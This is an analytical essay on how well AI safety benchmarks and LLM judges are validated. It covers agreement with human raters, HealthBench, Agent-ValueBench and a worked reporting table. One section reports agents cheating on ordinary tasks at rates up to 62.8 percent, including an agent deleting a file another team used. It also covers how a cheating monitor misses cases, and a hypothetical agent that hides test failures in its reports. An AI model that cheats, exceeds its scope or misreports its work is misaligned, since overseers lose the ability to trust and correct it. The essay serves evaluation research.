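The 53.4 percent figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured what users want. It is also approximate, because when two of Bean and colleagues' reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a version of kappa, which corrects for chance. Most of the benchmarks had answer keys, and only 17.1 percent used an LLM judge for any of the scoring, so the review's findings apply more to older tests than to rubrics.

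Safety benchmarks usually mention uncertainty but seldom measure it. Of the 210 benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 94 percent acknowledged uncertainty, typically with a disclaimer that doesn't show whether a score of 0.30 could easily have been 0.25 or 0.40. For 79 percent, a pass or fail rate was the main or only result. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

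About a third of benchmark papers compare their results with similar benchmarks, but those benchmarks may be no better tested. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have been validated in this sense. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as those for the same capability.

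Weak correlations don't prove that a safety benchmark is bad, since two teams can have different but reasonable definitions of bias. Different definitions don't as easily explain the result for BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social stereotypes. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. A company that reports it may mostly be showing that its model reasons well.

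### How often researchers check the judge

LLM judges appeared in less than 1 percent of text-generation papers before 2023 and in 46 percent in 2025. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37.4 percent) compared it with people. Yang and colleagues also report this as under 8 percent of all papers, but 37.4 percent is fairer because thousands of those papers had no judge to check. These comparisons don't seem to be becoming more common. In 2025, 16 percent of all papers compared a judge with people, which is about 35 percent of those that used one.

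Language models did the count, and their results matched those of human readers on 88.9 percent of a sample of 90 papers. The true share could therefore be several points higher or lower, but is unlikely to exceed half.

Papers that compare judges' scores with human scores often do so for overall quality, where judges do best. In 70 papers that people read closely, the correlations were moderately high for overall quality, but the medians for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. A good correlation for overall quality is therefore weak evidence that a judge applies a rubric correctly.

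The same thing happened in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, which had people and LLM judges rate 300 responses. The human and LLM ratings of single responses correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference, even though the researchers chose responses that covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. Agreement improved a good deal when they averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models. These averages may be good enough for comparing models, but a developer who blocks individual responses for being too deferential needs the judge to rate each one accurately.

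### Experts who write and review the criteria

HealthBench, one of the best-documented AI evaluations, uses criteria written by physicians. OpenAI, which built the test, also compared its judge's verdicts with doctors' verdicts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. But GPT-4.1 was also one of the models that outscored doctors, so it graded its own answers. Good average agreement doesn't rule out leniency toward those answers. OpenAI could check for it by calculating agreement separately for each model that wrote responses.

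A newer version, *HealthBench Professional* (2026), uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases, which is a stronger review than one expert's opinion. OpenAI also selected examples that its own current models handled poorly. This keeps the test from becoming too easy, but a score of 60 percent then doesn't show the quality of a typical answer. It may also make rival companies' models look better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI didn't select examples that were difficult for those models.

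The review was even more thorough for *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of which values an AI agent favors when two conflict. Psychologists checked each of its 4,335 tasks on six points, including whether the conflict was real and whether the two values would lead to visibly different behavior. Every task comes with two model sessions, one leaning toward each value. The psychologists also proofread the rubrics and rewrote unsound items. Each item has three possible scores, each with a description of the behavior that earns it. The paper also covers validation of the judge, which many papers leave out.

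Dong and colleagues define values as priorities that hold across situations. But when they ran the same models inside different agent software, the value scores changed. GPT-5.4 also showed different priorities as an agent than it did on multiple-choice versions of the same items. They conclude that the agent as a whole has values distinct from the underlying model's. Some of these scores may instead measure a response to the setup, which would not be a value under their definition. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to test whether an agent's priorities stay the same across many tasks in one setup.

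The 14 models also had very similar scores, with averages on one inventory of moral values all falling between 5.94 and 6.27. The models may really be alike, or the judge may give most sessions similar marks. The scores changed clearly when the researchers added instructions that pushed agents toward particular values, which counts against the second explanation. So the judge can detect an obvious change, but it could still miss a subtle difference between two models.

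### Two measures of cheating

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The result is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

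A gap that large is very unlikely to be noise. Smaller rates are harder to interpret from an average alone. Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0 percent could mean that it cheats in 8 percent of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two scenarios and never in the other 23. A company deploying the model would want to know which, because the second problem is easier to avoid.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This keeps the test useful for longer, but it also prevents outside experts from reviewing the criteria. Giving a few independent reviewers confidential access would solve most of this problem.

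UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured cheating with an LLM monitor that reads everything an agent did. Its researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it misses. Readers can use that estimate to correct the reported rate. Cases that people find are probably easier to spot, so the monitor may miss more than estimated. UK AISI describes its rates as lower bounds, which is right as long as false alarms are rare.

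The two organizations define cheating differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. In one of Faisal's examples from the Gray Swan test, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. UK AISI's definition would count this as cheating only if the agent had gone beyond the permitted scope or broken an explicit rule. The problem is common in AI safety. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes the field as lacking a shared measurement language.

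### From a failure rate to harm in the world

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark to demonstrate their recommendations. It tests how chatbots respond to American teenagers who describe mental health problems. An LLM judge rates the responses on five dimensions of an existing scale, and it gave the same rating as an expert on 77 percent of 30 items. With so few items, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 59 to 88 percent.

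They then combined the ratings with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how serious each problem is. In scenarios about suicide attempts, the potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave substandard responses in 12.5 percent of cases. The difference comes from assumed platform shares of 59 percent for ChatGPT and 3 percent for Claude. Potential harm per conversation was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 0.34, than for Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.52. A health agency deciding which company to talk to first would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

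The researchers acknowledge that they estimated the harm and did not observe it, so none of this tests prediction. Malik and colleagues went further with RewardBench 2 by comparing its scores with the quality of models that developers had trained. Yu and colleagues also credit MEDFAIR, a medical fairness benchmark, with linking its measures to established clinical ones.

### The checks side by side

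In the table, "yes" means an instrument's makers reported the check, "part" means they covered some of it, and "outside" means the results come from other researchers. The column on people includes comparisons with clinical scales. Makers may have run a check marked with a dash but published the results separately or kept them private.

| Instrument | Construct defined | Criteria and weights reviewed | Agreement with people | Stability | Structure | Sensitivity to real change | Prediction | Group bias | Effects of use |
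|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI-SPDAT | Part | Part | Outside | Outside | Outside | – | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Los Angeles revised tool | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| HealthBench | Yes | Part | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Outside |
| Agent-ValueBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Part | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan cheating test | Yes | – | – | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
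| UK AISI cheating monitor | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Part | – | – | – |
| Teen mental health benchmark | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | – | – | – | – | – |
| RewardBench 2 | Part | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| AI instruments with any result (of 6) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The counts are minimums, and these six AI instruments are better documented than most. As commonly expected, their evaluators usually compare a judge with people and rarely go further. The surveys also show that evaluators rarely go further, but outside the well-known benchmarks, even the familiar comparison with people is a minority practice. Most text-generation papers that use a judge don't report how well it agrees with people.

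The surveys' main results include no figures for the emptiest columns, which cover whether judges notice small changes in behavior, score groups of users fairly and stay accurate when developers train on the score. Many safety benchmarks test models for social bias, but those tests don't measure whether the benchmark's own scoring is biased.

The VI-SPDAT has results in more columns than any of the AI instruments. Nearly all of them came from outsiders, and most were unfavorable, so a full row isn't a mark of quality. The results did give communities a reason to stop relying on the score. The makers of the revised Los Angeles tool published its accuracy and racial gaps themselves, which let communities see both before deciding whether to adopt it.

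### Whether the checks cost too much

The cost depends on the check. Model calls are cheap. Sunkavalli made 110,571 of them for about $460, or less than half a cent each. At that price, the 90 calls in the twenty-pair test of sensitivity would cost under 40 cents. Transcripts of coding agents are much longer than school essays, so the test might actually cost several dollars. That is still little compared with the cost of an evaluation like Agent-ValueBench, which has 60,000 agent sessions.

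Human grading costs more, but many researchers have already paid for it. In Yang and colleagues' survey, 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human graders without comparing them. In about 137 of these (76.3 percent), the judge and the people graded at least one of the same criteria. If all 137 had reported the comparison, the share of papers using an LLM judge that checked it against people would have risen from 37 to about 58 percent. In some of the 137, people and the judge may have graded different responses, but the researchers needed only to run the judge again on the responses that people had graded.

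The objection is stronger for group bias and prediction. A fair test of dialects requires speakers of those dialects, and a test of prediction requires records of real use, which a university team building a benchmark usually doesn't have. Yu and colleagues label each item on their own checklist as low, medium or high effort, and worry that demanding requirements could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. It would be reasonable to expect a benchmark's makers to do the easier checks and companies to test prediction, since companies have the records and decide what to release.

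### Whether models change too fast

A study that follows an agent for six months may finish after the developer has replaced the agent. But most of the checks concern the rubric and the judge, which can stay in use for many models. Gray Swan has scored 20 models on its cheating test and 54 on its test of safeguards against chemical weapons, and one careful validation of the scoring would support all of those results.

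It would not support them equally, because the judge may misread a new model's style, so people still have to grade a small sample of each new model's writing. Changes in the judge are easier to catch by regrading a fixed set, as Sunkavalli did with 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the essay study.

Slow predictive studies are still worth finishing. If a high honesty score was associated with fewer hidden failures in five retired agents, that is some evidence about what the same score means for a sixth. If it wasn't, the developer knows not to rely on the rubric for the next release. The relationship could change with a new kind of model, so older results can't entirely replace new ones.

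### Whether a check applies

Not every check applies to every score. When a program scores answers by exact match with a key, there is no judge to compare with human raters, and 81.3 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review scored at least some answers this way. A high alpha is not a strength in a rubric whose criteria cover different things. A claim that a model passed a particular exam doesn't need a test of prediction, although people who cite the result usually mean to claim more than that.

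*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a reliability statistic calculated from a judge's verdicts depends partly on which responses the judge graded, though some researchers treat it as a property of the judge. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on two sets of responses, with random errors that have a variance of 1 on both. If the first set comes from very different models and its true scores have a variance of 9, the reliability is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. If the second set comes from similar models and its true scores have a variance of 1, the reliability is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50.

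The paper recommends checking how often the judge's verdicts match labels known to be right, in which direction the judge errs, and whether its verdicts change with the wording of the instructions. These checks take more work than calculating a statistic from the verdicts alone, because they require trusted labels or several versions of the instructions.

An evaluator who thinks a check doesn't apply can say so and explain why. Readers can then dispute the reason, which they can't do if the evaluator skips the check without comment.

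### Reporting aids proposed in 2026

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for this information. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed one, a set of five forms with 45 questions. The forms cover the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the evaluation of the judge. The questions include what the criteria miss, whose values they express, which version of the judge the evaluator used and when, what harm a wrong result could do, and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

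Chehbouni and colleagues criticize evaluators for usually reporting only a correlation with some reference. Their forms may not prevent this, because an evaluator can answer "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" with that same correlation. The forms cover how a task affects different populations, but no question specifically covers whether the judge grades equally good work from different groups alike, detects small changes in behavior, or gives scores that predict later outcomes.

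Usami and colleagues proposed a datasheet for judges, which Sunkavalli describes as a protocol for reporting the judges' psychometric properties. Yang and colleagues' checklist is shorter but stricter on one point, because it asks for a comparison with people on each criterion. Yu and colleagues ask evaluators to record the exact judge version, prompts and rubric.

Another aid, the free software released with *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), covers some of the checks. It grades each criterion in a separate call, lets the judge model mark a criterion as one it can't assess, combines several judges, and reports kappa and costs. Rao and Callison-Burch used it to grade three AI research assistants with two judges. Both judges ranked Gemini's assistant first and OpenAI's second, but the difference was statistically significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) and not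 with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). OpenAI's assistant scored 0.620 with the first judge and 0.771 with the second, so readers could easily misread a score reported without the judge's name.

In another test using the software, on 100 artificial chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash classified the length of responses correctly 81 percent of the time. It recognized 70 percent of the responses that were too short but only 14 percent of those that were too long. A developer who trained a model with this judge and looked only at the 81 percent would not expect the judge to miss most of the responses that were too long.

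Software like this makes the early checks easier to run, especially agreement and stability. It can't supply later bug reports or recruit speakers of a dialect, so researchers may do the same few checks more neatly and still omit the others.

Publishing the numbers behind a result also lets readers find mistakes. Yu and colleagues estimate how often users meet a harmful response by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. For Claude 3 Haiku, they report 0.0115 for violence and extremism and 0.0012 for sexual content. Their published inputs give about 0.0015 and 0.0090, which reverses the order, so the two results were probably swapped.

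For the coding agent, a useful record could fit on one page. The entries below are invented.

| Check | Published result | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the closing message admits every failure in the test log | If the agent's tasks change |
| Criteria and weights | Five engineers reviewed both; no message can pass without the admission | After any edit to the rubric |
| Agreement with people | On 400 messages, the judge missed 10% of hidden failures and failed 2% of honest messages | For each new agent |
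| Stability | A second judge's average score was 0.08 lower | When the judge changes |
| Structure | Not applicable, because the criteria cover separate duties | If anyone reports a general honesty score |
| Sensitivity | The judge caught 9 of 10 changes to honesty and ignored 10 of 10 surface edits | When the judge or rubric changes |
| Prediction | Not yet known; 3,000 real sessions under review | After each major release |
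| Group bias | The judge marked one criterion as met less often for requests in African American English; revision under way | After the revision |
| Effects of use | The developer also trains on this rubric; people grade 200 messages at each checkpoint | Throughout training |

Two of these entries are unflattering and one is missing, but a reader could still use the score sensibly. If one agent scored 0.84 with the first judge and another scored 0.81 with the second, the reader would know that the judges differ in severity by more than the gap between the agents.
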